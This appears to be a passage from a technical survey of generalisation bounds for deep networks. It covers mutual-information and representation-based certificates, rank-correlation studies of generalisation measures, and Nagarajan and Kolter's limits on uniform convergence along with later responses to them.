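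The error is in a step of the proof that fixes the trained network and then treats the training examples as independent draws from the distribution. This is valid for a network chosen independently of the data. But training fits the network to these examples, so once the network is known, they are no longer typical draws. Their average loss is lower than that of new examples, and a generalisation bound has to limit this gap. For a network fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would add only 0.1 points with 1.28 million examples, and the bound would not need regions.

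The figures for the 30 networks are therefore not guarantees, even though each is above the measured test error. Than and Phan's more general theorem, which also uses the network's expected error within each region, relies on the same step.

### How much does the network reveal about its training set?

Conditional mutual information offers a valid way to account for the dependence between a network and its training examples. Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced the approach in 2020. Take 2n labelled examples, arrange them in n pairs, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. The other n examples stay unused. Now show someone all 2n examples and the trained network, but not the results of the tosses. The conditional mutual information I is the amount that the network reveals about the tosses, averaged over many repetitions. For a loss between 0 and 1,

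expected generalisation gap ≤ √(2I/n).

Let d_i be the difference between the losses on the two examples in pair i. The gap between the unused half and the training half is (1/n) Σ_i s_i d_i, where the sign s_i is +1 or −1 depending on the toss. If the network carried no information about the tosses, the signs would be independent of the losses and the gap would be zero on average, with typical fluctuations of at most about 1/√n. The average gap can be non-zero only if the losses are correlated with the signs, and the amount of information the network carries about the tosses limits that correlation.

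The information terms in the bounds for visited weights can be infinite, but here I is at most n ln 2, the information in n coin tosses. If a network memorises its training set so that the training examples can be recognised, I reaches this maximum and the bound is 1.18, which is vacuous. The bound falls below 1 when I is less than about 72% of the maximum.

Hellström and Durisi reduced the bound in 2022 by counting only the information that the losses on each pair give about the toss. Suppose a network classifies every training example correctly and gets 10% of new examples wrong. In 90% of the pairs both losses are zero, so they give no information about the toss. In the other 10% the misclassified example must be the unused one, which identifies the toss. The information is then 0.1 × ln 2 per pair, and the formula gives a bound of 37%. For a network trained on random labels with 90% test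 error, it gives 112%.

According to Bazinet and colleagues, bounds of this kind tend to be non-vacuous for networks trained by SGD, but their guarantee differs from that of a held-out test. Some versions bound only the expected gap, averaged over training sets, so a particular network can have a larger gap. Others hold with high probability, but they limit the error on the unused half of the 2n examples rather than on new ones, and anyone who has those examples and their labels can measure that error directly.

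Estimating I also requires many training runs, because I depends on how the network varies with the coin tosses and each run uses only one set of tosses. The approach is therefore better suited to studying a training method than to certifying a single network.

### Counting the features a language model uses

Two methods from 2026 try to make a certificate more informative by basing it on a network's internal features. One is Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's bound. Its complexity measure, which they call the sparse semantic dimension, is P ln(em/P), where P is the number of autoencoder features in use out of m available. With the language model and the autoencoder fixed, calibration texts determine which features are in use, and separate held-out texts give the bound.

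With 6,250 calibration sequences and 70,000 held-out sequences of 32 tokens each, the bound breaks down as follows, in bits per token:

| Part of the bound | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss when the model uses only features in the pool | 7.35 | 6.39 |
| Difference from the original model's loss | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Allowance for texts that need other features | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Complexity term | 6.96 | 6.49 |
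| Total, including sampling error | 14.86 | 13.60 |
| *Random guessing* | *15.62* | *17.97* |

Both bounds are below the level of random guessing, but this depends on the calibration set. With only about 1,000 calibration sequences, a third of the texts needed features outside GPT-2's pool, and allowing for them raised the bound to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous. For Gemma-2B, 10% of the texts needed features outside the pool, and the bound remained non-vacuous at 15.42 bits. On sequences of random tokens, both bounds were vacuous (25.23 bits for GPT-2 and 27.17 for Gemma-2B), as they should be, because random tokens have no pattern to predict.

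Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal certify the original weights but, like Lotfi's group, mix the model's predictions with random guessing, in their case in equal shares. The guarantee therefore limits the average loss of the mixed predictions on new sequences from the same source, not the loss of the unmixed model.

The complexity term is a weaker measure of sparsity than its name suggests. GPT-2's pool contained 24,390 of the 24,576 available features, so nearly every feature was in use somewhere. P ln(em/P), at about 24,600, is only an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of possible pools. The exact logarithm is about 1,100, because the 186 features left out determine the pool. Using the exact value would reduce the complexity term from 7 bits to about 1.5. If every feature were in use, only one pool would be possible and the exact term would be zero. The bound would then be close to Hoeffding's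 inequality, which adds only about 0.08 bits to the loss measured on the same texts.

### Certifying a network through its representation

The method of Göring and colleagues uses the output of the last hidden layer. They test how well a very simple classifier works on these features. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the most common label among the k training examples with the most similar features. The certificate has four steps:

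1. Split the training set into five parts. For each part, train a new network on the other four, using the same recipe as for the original.
2. On the part left out, measure how often the nearest-neighbour classifier gets the label wrong when it uses the new network's features.
3. On the same examples, measure how often this classifier disagrees with the new network itself.
4. On separate unlabelled inputs, measure how often the new network disagrees with the original, which learned from all five parts.

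If the original network makes a mistake, at least one of these three things must have happened. The sum of their rates, each with an allowance for sampling error, is therefore an upper limit on the original network's test error. Göring and colleagues used the standard test images, without their labels, for the last step. The table shows bounds that hold with probability 0.95, averaged over two or three runs.

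| Data | Network | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small vision transformer | 12.3% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 44.6% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 21.2% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small vision transformer | 37.1% | 99.3% |

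For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour classifier had an error of 5.7% and disagreed with the new network 1.8% of the time, while the new and original networks disagreed 1.2% of the time. These rates sum to 8.7%, and sampling error accounts for the rest of the 12.4% bound. For the transformer on CIFAR-100, the same three rates were 43.7%, 20.2% and 35.4%. Leaving out a fifth of the data changed more than a third of the transformer's predictions, so the certificate fails partly because training was unstable.

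The guarantee covers the original network, with its weights and predictions unchanged, and that network can be trained on every labelled example. It holds only if the initial weights, the order of the data and the random image alterations are fixed in advance. It also requires five further training runs and a set of unlabelled inputs.

The CIFAR-10 bound for ResNet-18 is lower than the 17.36% that Bazinet and colleagues obtained for the same architecture. The comparison is not exact, because their target network was trained on fewer images and had a higher test error, and their bound holds with probability 0.99. Both methods train a network on part of the data, test it on held-out data, and use unlabelled inputs to relate it to the target network.

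The nearest-neighbour classifier is included to show where the errors come from, but the guarantee does not require it. The examples left out in step 1 have labels, so one can measure the new network's error on them directly. This error is never larger than the sum of the rates in steps 2 and 3, so the resulting bound is at least as good.

Göring and colleagues also report much smaller bounds for features that don't depend on the target data. With features from DINOv2, a large image model that they left unchanged, the error bound was 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.1% on ImageNet, compared with measured errors of 0.9% and 20.9%. These figures apply to a nearest-neighbour classifier built on the features, not to a network's own final layer. With the features fixed, the method is an ordinary held-out test that uses a fifth of the labelled target data.

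Their experiments explain generalisation better than the certificate does. In one, they trained six-layer networks to recognise house numbers, with a penalty that pushed the features of same-class examples apart. Training accuracy stayed close to 100%, but test accuracy fell towards chance as the nearest-neighbour classifier got worse. This suggests that grouping examples by class in feature space helps to cause generalisation. However, the penalty acted on every hidden layer, so it may also have damaged other properties of the network.

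Another experiment may help to explain why PAC-Bayes bounds are often loose. Göring and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. At a noise level of 0.01, the network's accuracy fell to 67%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier using the noisy network's features still reached 84%. The final layer was more fragile than the features it received, and a bound on the average error of noisy networks has to include the resulting mistakes.

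## Does the bound rank networks correctly?

A bound can be far too large and still rank networks correctly. If it were 1,000 times the generalisation gap for every network, it would be vacuous for any gap above 0.1%, but the network with the smallest bound would always have the smallest gap. The quantity inside the bound would then be a good candidate for explaining why some networks generalise better than others. A valid bound can also rank networks incorrectly. For example, bounds of 40% and 30% are valid for networks with gaps of 5% and 10%, but the network with the larger bound has the smaller gap.

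To test the ranking, researchers train many networks with different settings, then compare the order of the bounds with the order of the generalisation gaps. Constant factors do not affect the order, so these studies usually drop them. The studies also include measures that no theorem supports.

### Two rank correlations

Kendall's τ is an average over all pairs of networks. A pair counts as +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap, and as −1 if it has the smaller gap. The average is 1 if the orderings by measure and by gap agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The next table gives an example with four networks.

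| Network | Layers | Step size | Gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Small | 20% | 50 |
| B | 2 | Large | 18% | 60 |
| C | 8 | Small | 12% | 20 |
| D | 8 | Large | 10% | 30 |

The measure ranks four of the six pairs of networks correctly, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. But all four correct pairs combine a shallow network with a deep one, and the measure misranks both pairs of equal depth.

To expose such cases, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) computes τ within groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training. The average τ over all groups for that hyperparameter is ψ, and the average of ψ over all hyperparameters is Ψ. In the example, ψ is 1 for depth and −1 for step size, so Ψ is 0. In the paper's experiment, a measure that ordered networks by depth and was otherwise random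 would have a τ of 0.36 but a Ψ of 0.11.

### Ten thousand convolutional networks

In 2019 Jiang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout (the share of neurons switched off at random during training), step size, depth, optimiser, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and width. They used three values for each, which gave 3^7 = 2,187 networks. With five repetitions and a further run on the house-number dataset SVHN, they trained more than 10,000 networks in total.

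The researchers trained each network until its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01 and discarded the few that never reached it. Without a common stopping point, the training loss alone could have predicted much of the generalisation gap. They also left out data augmentation, because many networks could not reach the target loss with it.

The table shows a selection of the more than 40 measures. Sharpness is the inverse of how far the weights can move before the training error exceeds 10%. The PAC-Bayes version moves the weights at random, while the sharpness versions move them in the worst direction. "Magnitude-aware" means the permitted change in each weight is proportional to its size.

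| Measure | τ | Ψ | ψ for depth | ψ for dropout | ψ for step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.56 | −0.48 | −0.91 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Spectral bound, reference matrices zero | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 | −0.67 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.30 | 0.12 | −0.91 | −0.20 | 0.54 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.83 | −0.72 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.52 | 0.17 |
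| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Inverse margin | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.76 | −0.59 | 0.23 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.08 | 0.71 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.82 | −0.36 | 0.72 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| *True gap plus random noise* | *0.71* | *0.49* | *0.72* | *0.66* | *0.54* |

The last row shows the result of ranking the networks by their true gap after adding noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Even this ranking has a Ψ of only 0.49, because many of the networks have similar gaps. The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for the path norm, with a Ψ of 0.28 and a ψ of −0.19 for dropout. It also lists the inverse margin with the opposite sign, apparently because that row shows the margin itself.

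The spectral bound ranks networks worse than chance for each of the seven hyperparameters. Deeper networks had smaller gaps but larger products of spectral norms. The coefficients for dropout and step size are also strongly negative, so depth is not the only problem. Dividing the product by the margin raises Ψ only from −0.48 to −0.46. Using the initial weights as reference matrices lowers the bound's Ψ from −0.43 to −0.51. This is evidence against the idea that networks closer to their initialisation generalise better. Distance from initialisation still had a negative correlation among networks trained without weight decay.

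For Frobenius norms, the poor ranking comes mostly from depth. Jiang and colleagues also tested a "sum of Frobenius norms", which has the same coefficient ψ as the product for every hyperparameter except depth. For depth, its ψ is 0.91 instead of −0.91, which raises Ψ from 0.12 to 0.38.

The path norm has the best Ψ of the norms in the table, but much of this also comes from depth. Its ψ averages 0.21 over the other six hyperparameters, compared with 0.46 for magnitude-aware sharpness. These studies also use the L2 path norm, so the good ranking is for a quantity that has no useful bound.

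Sharpness behaves similarly. Magnitude-aware sharpness has the highest Ψ in the table, slightly above that of the noisy true gap. But when Jiang and colleagues turned it into a full generalisation bound, Ψ fell to −0.06. The bound's coefficients for depth and width match those of a plain parameter count, which suggests that the parameter count in the formula outweighs the sharpness.

The results on SVHN were similar, with a Ψ of 0.52 for magnitude-aware sharpness, 0.29 for the path norm and −0.33 for the spectral bound.

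A measure that correlates negatively with the generalisation gap can still help predict it. Jiang and colleagues scored each measure from 0 to 1 by how much its ranking of networks helps predict the ranking of their gaps, in either direction, once up to two hyperparameters are known. The spectral bound with initial weights as reference scored 0.056 and magnitude-aware sharpness 0.054. Spectral norms therefore carry some information about generalisation, but in these networks larger norms went with smaller gaps.

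### Why noise can raise the norms and lower the gap

Dropout is the clearest case. Ranking networks by dropout rate alone, with more dropout predicting a smaller gap, gives a ψ of 0.97. But more dropout also tended to increase the spectral norms, the norm of all the weights and the distance from initialisation.

A likely explanation is that training stopped at the same loss for every network. Noise slows training, so a network needs more steps to reach that loss, and its weights have more time to move. The number of steps needed to reach a loss of 0.1 had a ψ of −0.86 for dropout and −0.66 for batch size, so networks that took longer usually had smaller gaps. Random steps also move the weights away from their starting point even when they don't reduce the loss. After t independent steps of equal size, the typical distance is proportional to √t.

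Dropout can reduce the generalisation gap by preventing the network from relying on any single neuron, an effect that the norms do not measure. This is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee a small gap for networks with small norms and a large margin but do not imply that networks with larger norms have larger gaps.

Smaller batches also add noise, but their effect is less uniform. They tended to move the weights farther from initialisation, but the norm of all the weights tended to fall along with the generalisation gap.

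### Average case and worst case

An average over many comparisons can hide a systematic failure. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) therefore judges each measure by its worst result. The paper compares two settings that differ in one hyperparameter and computes the sign-error, the share of network pairs that the measure ranks wrongly. In the four-network example, the sign-error is 0 for both changes in depth and 1 for both changes in step size, so the average is 0.5 and the worst case is 1.

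The average sign-error is roughly (1 − Ψ)/2. By this conversion, magnitude-aware sharpness ranked about 24% of the pairs in the 2019 study wrongly, and the spectral bound about 72%.

For the new test, Dziugaite and colleagues varied the step size, width, depth, dataset and number of training examples. They trained ten networks per setting with different random seeds, which gives 100 pairs for each comparison of two settings. They excluded pairs whose gaps were too close to tell apart, then evaluated 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs.

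None of the measures passed, because each one ranked every pair wrongly for at least one change of setting. On SVHN alone, some measures did well in about 90% of the comparisons.

As in 2019, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures based on flatness (low sharpness) did well on average, while the spectral measures did badly. Most measures again ranked networks of different widths poorly, partly because width made little difference to the gap. Only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between widths were left after the noise filter.

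The good results for depth did not hold. On CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance on average when depth changed. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when depth increased from three to four but failed completely from four to five.

The results for step size changed too, and norm-based measures now do better than the others. One possible reason is that most of the 2019 networks used dropout and none of the 2020 networks did. A ranking can therefore depend on which networks are compared, even on the same dataset.

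Dziugaite and colleagues also explain why a correlation between the norm and the error may fail when someone changes the network directly. Doubling the weight vector of a linear classifier doubles its norm but leaves every prediction unchanged. The norm may correlate with the error as long as the same training algorithm sets the weights, without affecting the error.

### Datasets, training-set sizes, widths and depths

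*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) lists seven requirements for a good theory. Its predictions should vary correctly with the difficulty of the data, the number of training examples, the architecture and the training algorithm. They should also be close to the true error, practical to compute and backed by a proof. A bound can meet some of these requirements and fail others.

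Margin bounds rank networks best when the networks differ in their training data. They tend to be larger for harder datasets and for random labels, as in the experiments of Bartlett and colleagues. Bounds based on the VC dimension, or on everything an architecture can express, do not increase in either case.

Most of the measures tested in 2020 correctly decreased as the number of training examples grew, but some based on Frobenius norms increased, mainly in small networks.

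Most margin bounds also grow with width, although wider networks usually generalise at least as well as narrow ones. Valle-Pérez and Louis name two exceptions that shrink with width, including one based on the L2 path norm. In the 2019 study, the ψ for width was −0.24 for the spectral bound, 0.18 for the path norm and 0.27 for magnitude-aware sharpness. Even a noisy version of the true gap scored only 0.36, so these figures are less informative than the results for depth.

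A bound can change with depth differently from the measure it is based on. All the margin bounds that Valle-Pérez and Louis reviewed grow with depth, most of them exponentially, but the path norm by itself had a ψ of 0.93 for depth in 2019. A useful theorem would have to avoid adding a factor that reverses the path norm's ordering of networks.

Valle-Pérez and Louis propose a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. The smaller this probability, the larger the bound. In 2020 they tested it in more than 1,000 experiments on 19 architectures and five image datasets. The bound was non-vacuous and followed differences between datasets, architectures and training-set sizes, but it did not capture the effects of width or optimiser choice. It also applies to a classifier drawn at random from those that fit the data, rather than to the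 network that training produced.

### Newer tests

Experiments on larger networks have since raised doubts about the path norm. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. With SGD and a step size of 0.01, the path norm was about 10^5 for the smallest training sets. Switching to Adam lowered it to about 0.1, and reducing Adam's step size to 0.001 brought it back to between 10^5 and 10^6. The test error hardly changed. The path norm's coefficients for step size and optimiser were already weak in 2019, at 0.05 and 0.15.

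Zhang and Louis found that the same step-size change also reversed the path norm's trend with the fraction of random labels. A standard PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the optimiser but had nearly the same value for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, despite their different test errors. The bound based on random weights ranked two-class versions of the three datasets correctly.

Normalisation layers are one source of this instability, because they can make a network's output independent of the overall size of its weights. Zhang and Louis prove that, in that case, a run with a constant step size can be matched by one with an exponentially growing step size and adjusted weight decay. After t steps, the two networks compute the same function, but the weights in the second run are α^(−t) times as large, for a constant α slightly below 1. With a momentum of 0.9, a step size of 0.1 and weight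 decay of 0.0005, α can be 0.9995. The weights are then about 22,000 times as large after 20,000 steps, and any measure based on their raw size grows with them. Jiang and colleagues cancelled this effect by merging the normalisation layers into the weights before computing their measures.

Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should respond to the optimiser, because optimisers can find different functions. They criticise measures that change greatly when the test error stays almost the same. Stability alone is not enough, since the parameter count was among the most stable measures in their tests but had a Ψ of −0.15 in the 2019 study.

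The evidence for sharpness has held up better on convolutional networks. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) repeated the correlation tests with three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*. Sharpness again tended to correlate positively with the generalisation gap, while the results for norms and margins were mixed. Their "path norm" is the sum of the logarithms of the layers' Frobenius norms, which ranks networks in the same order as the product of those norms, so it does not test the actual path norm.

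They also used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 sets, aiming for the smallest gap between accuracy on the training images and on distorted test images. A score of 0 means always choosing the best network, and a score of 1 means always choosing the worst. Sharpness scored 0.14, accuracy on undistorted validation images 0.18 and random choice 0.39. The difference between the scores for sharpness and validation accuracy is within the uncertainty of the experiment. A small gap does not guarantee high accuracy, because a network can do equally badly on both sets of images.

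*Flatness After All?* (2025) reports a τ of 0.84 between the gap and a flatness measure based on the rank of the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the curvature of the loss. But in 2026 Tuci and colleagues found that ordinary sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap in loss for GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text with AdamW, a variant of Adam commonly used for language models. GPT-2 is small by current standards, and none of these studies repeats the 2019 design on a large language model.

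## Does the bound shrink with more data? The limits of uniform convergence

More training data usually lowers a network's test error, so a bound that explains generalisation should also fall as the training set size n grows. Most norm-based bounds contain a factor of 1/√n, but they can still increase with n because they multiply this factor by norms that can grow faster than √n. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured this growth and proved that, for some learning problems, no uniform convergence bound can be small.

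### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST training sets of different sizes. They used a batch size of 1 and stopped training each network when 99% of its training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that the networks were comparable.

The test error fell as n^−0.43. The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and the distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^0.4, so the two spectral bounds of 2017 grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of 3.3, while the bounds rose by a factor of at least 6.6.

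These exponents are roughly consistent. If the spectral norms of all five layers grew at the same rate, each would grow as n^0.2 and their product as n. The ratio of distance to spectral norm in the correction factor would also grow as n^0.2. Multiplying the two and dividing by √n gives n^0.7. A bound that counts parameters is vacuous here, but it falls as n^−0.5, close to the rate at which the test error falls.

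The next table gives the effect of 16 times as much data in other settings, calculated from the growth rates that Nagarajan and Kolter report.

| Change to the main experiment | Bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rise 6.6-fold | Falls 3.3-fold |
| Width 128 | Rise 13.5-fold | – |
| Width 2,000 | Rise 8.9-fold | – |
| Batch size 32 | Fall 1.9-fold | Falls 3.4-fold |
| One hidden layer of width 50,000 | Fall 1.2-fold | Falls 2.6-fold |

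With 16,384 training examples, increasing the batch size lowered the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, although the test error rose slightly. Smaller batches moved the weights farther from their starting point, as in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

Nagarajan and Kolter also tried to repair the bounds. Setting γ to the median margin slowed the growth to n^0.48, but then half the training examples fall short of the margin, so the first term of the bound is already 50%. One could also measure distance from a better centre than the initial weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) explains that this is allowed because adding the same fixed function to every member of a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged. But when Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same initial weights on independent training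 sets, the distance between the two solutions also grew with n, much like the distance from initialisation, so no choice of centre can remove the growth.

The norms also grew with n when the networks minimised squared error, so the growth is not fully explained by cross-entropy loss, which keeps making the weights larger. Still, all these experiments use fully connected networks on MNIST. In the 2020 study that judged measures by their worst result, most of them decreased with more data.

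### A classifier that memorises noise

Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the growth to uniform convergence, the guarantee that training and test error are close for every function in a class at once. Their main example is a linear classifier, and most of the argument is a few lines of arithmetic.

1. **The data.** Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has a signal part s = 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and a noise part z with D coordinates. Each noise coordinate is an independent normal draw with mean zero and variance 32/D, so z has a length of about √32 ≈ 5.7 and contains no information about the label. D is much larger than n.
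2. **Training.** The weights start at zero. One gradient step increases y f(x) on all the training examples, which gives signal weights w_s = 2nu and noise weights w_z = Σ y_i z_i. The noise weights are simply the training examples' noise vectors added together with their labels as signs.
3. **A new example.** The signal contributes w_s · s = 4y to the output. The new noise vector is almost perpendicular to w_z and typically contributes only about 32√(n/D). With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, that is about 1, so the signal decides the prediction and the test error is about 0.004%.
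4. **A training example.** The sum w_z includes this example's own noise vector, which adds about 32 in the correct direction. The value of y f(x) is therefore about 36.
5. **A flipped example.** Take a training example and reverse the sign of z, leaving the signal and the label alone. The noise now contributes −32 instead of 32, so y f(x) is about −28 and the classifier is wrong.

The classifier gets almost every new example right but every flipped training example wrong. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the flipped training set is as likely to occur as the original.

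The example also reproduces the growth of the norms, since the weight vector has a length of about 6√n. Multiplying this by the input length of 5.7 and dividing by √n and by the training margin of 36 gives 0.94 for every n. The complexity term in the standard bound for linear classifiers is twice that, so the bound always exceeds 1 and is vacuous.

### Why a smaller class does not help

After the random-label experiment, the natural remedy was to consider only the functions that training finds. Nagarajan and Kolter restrict the class of functions as far as possible. They choose a collection of training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ and include only the functions learned from those sets. In the linear example, every function in such a class can have a test error below a small ε.

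A two-sided bound limits the absolute difference between test and training error, and it must hold for every function in the class on every training set in the collection. Suppose δ = 1/4, and let S′ be the flipped version of training set S. Because S and S′ are equally likely, discarding one set from every such pair would remove half the probability, but at most a quarter may be discarded. The collection therefore contains both S and S′ with probability at least 1/2.

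For nearly all such S, the function learned from S has a test error below ε but misclassifies every point in S′. That function is in the class and S′ is in the collection, so the bound must be at least 1 − ε. The bound is therefore vacuous, even though the function has zero training error and a generalisation gap below ε.

The same argument applies to bounds whose value depends on the function, such as margin bounds. Any such two-sided bound is close to vacuous for most training sets. Nagarajan and Kolter also prove that the usual PAC-Bayes bounds, although normally stated in one direction only, cannot be smaller than the best two-sided bound. Replacing covering numbers with Rademacher complexity or PAC-Bayes therefore does not avoid this limit.

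Setting w_z to zero gives a compressed classifier with few weights, low test error and a small bound. In this example, however, no argument based on two-sided uniform convergence can extend that guarantee to the original classifier.

### Two spheres in 1,000 dimensions

To see whether ordinary training has the same effect, Nagarajan and Kolter drew inputs uniformly from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU neurons to tell the spheres apart, using SGD with a batch size of 64. As they increased the training set from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n.

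They then moved each training example straight inwards or outwards onto the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The new dataset has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified all of it, even when trained on about 60,000 examples.

Plots of the decision boundary show why. Near a training example, the boundary bends around both spheres, so the moved copy, only 0.1 away, receives the same label as the original. Random points on these spheres are typically about 1.4 or more apart, so a new example lies far from all of these bends. Near the new example, the boundary usually separates the two spheres correctly.

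Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn functions that are simple on a large scale but irregular close to the training examples. The irregularities hardly affect test error but make two-sided bounds large. The sphere experiment supports the conjecture for one artificial task. Nagarajan and Kolter also give a proof for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and fixed hidden weights, but nobody has proved the conjecture for an ordinary image classifier.

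### How much does the theorem rule out?

On the most pessimistic reading, these results ended the attempt to explain deep learning with statistical learning theory. The bounds grow with more data, uniform convergence provably fails, and a successful explanation would have to give up worst-case guarantees over a class of functions.

The theorem shows only that two-sided uniform convergence can fail, not that it must fail for a given network and dataset. Nagarajan and Kolter say it might still work if training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. Their linear problem also changes with the training set size n, because the signal becomes weaker and the noise must have more dimensions as n grows.

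The theorem's restriction to two-sided bounds matters more, because a useful bound only has to limit how far test error can exceed training error. On the flipped dataset the opposite happens: the error on that dataset is 100%, while the test error is close to zero. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, point out that the argument can never rule out a one-sided bound for an algorithm that generalises well. If nearly all training sets lead to a test error below ε, the class can be restricted to the functions learned from those sets, and none of these functions can have a test error that exceeds its training error by more than ε.

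This reply is logically correct but somewhat circular, since choosing that class requires already knowing the test errors. Nagarajan and Kolter think it is difficult to make the existing tools purely one-sided. Ebtekar and colleagues note that using a one-sided bound shrinks it by only a small constant factor with Rademacher complexity, but by much more with some other methods.

A one-sided bound would still need a well-chosen class of classifiers. In the linear example, reversing the signal weights and keeping the noise weights gives the classifier (−w_s, w_z). It has the same norm as the original and fits every training example, with y f(x) at about −4 + 32 = 28. On new examples only the reversed signal counts, so it is wrong almost every time. So no useful bound, one-sided or not, can cover every classifier of that norm that fits the training data.

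Algorithmic stability avoids the problem because it compares two runs of the same algorithm instead of all the functions in a class. If we leave one example out of training in the linear problem, y f(x) for that example drops from about 36 to about 4, so it is still classified correctly. By the identity behind the stability bounds, the expected gap is the average increase in loss on an example when it is left out, here about 0.004%. The averaging is essential, because uniform stability takes the worst case over all possible test examples, including the flipped copy of the example left out. That copy goes from misclassified to correctly classified, so the bound is vacuous.

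*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) reports the same weakness of uniform stability in experiments, where the example with the worst stability usually lies far from the observed data. The paper instead certifies stability for a particular model and training algorithm. On a small synthetic dataset, its bounds were consistently tighter than the provable uniform stability bounds derived from the work of Hardt and colleagues. The method also gave reasonably tight bounds for models trained on the embeddings of small language models such as Gemma-4-E2B, though not for the language models themselves.

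### Using a surrogate that forgets the noise

The argument also leaves room for applying uniform convergence to a different function. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, pair the learned function h with a surrogate Q and split the expected gap into three parts:

expected gap of h = E[test error of h − test error of Q] + E[gap of Q] + E[training error of Q − training error of h].

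Only the middle part needs uniform convergence. A good surrogate resembles h on new data but lacks the details of the training set that h memorised. It may have a higher training error than h, and the last part accounts for that.

Negrea and colleagues test the idea on a problem modelled on the flipped-noise example. Each input is a string of 2d bits, and its label records whether at most d of them are 1. The learned classifier is wrong only on the opposites of its training inputs, formed by flipping every bit. With 40 bits and 50,000 examples, its test error is at most 0.000005%, because the opposites are a tiny share of the 2^40 possible inputs. But the dataset of opposites is as likely to be drawn as the original, and the classifier gets essentially all of it wrong, so the two-sided bound is close to 1.

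The surrogate forgets the first k bits of each training input and redraws them at random every time it makes a prediction. It then errs on any particular opposite with a probability of only about 2^−k. Forgetting enough bits makes the surrogate's class small enough for uniform convergence, and the resulting bound on the expected gap of the original classifier is

(n − 1)/2^(2d) + 2√(ln 2) × √(n((2d − k)n + 1)) / 2^k.

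With 40 bits, 50,000 examples and k = 25, this is about 1%.

The construction requires us to know which details the classifier memorised and to show that removing them leaves its test error low. Both are easy in a designed problem. For a trained deep network, we must first find a suitable surrogate and then show that its test error is close to the network's. The surrogate certificates of Bazinet and colleagues address the second task by measuring disagreement between the surrogate and the network on additional inputs.

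### Covering only functions that fit the data

Zhou and colleagues still apply the bound to the learned function, but make it cover fewer other functions. They study linear regression with noisy labels, where only a few input features carry the signal and the rest are a very large number of weak "junk" features. They take the shortest weight vector that fits the noisy training data exactly. Its expected squared error on new data tends to the noise variance σ², the lowest value any predictor can reach. This is known as benign overfitting, because fitting the noise does not raise the error in the limit.

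Two-sided uniform convergence fails in this problem too. This is easiest to show when there is no signal. A predictor trained on the data with the signs of the junk features flipped outputs −y on every original input whose label is y. Its average squared error is about 4σ² on the original data but only σ² on new data. Any two-sided bound must be at least the difference between these errors, about 3σ², which is three times the value needed to explain why the shortest solution works.

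Zhou and colleagues solve this by including only predictors with zero error on the actual training set. This excludes the predictor learned from the reversed data, so it no longer inflates the bound. The class now depends on the training set, but this form of uniform convergence has long been standard for problems without label noise. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the norm is at most α times the minimum, the largest expected error in the class tends to α²σ². A norm 10% above the minimum therefore increases the error by at most 21% in the limit.

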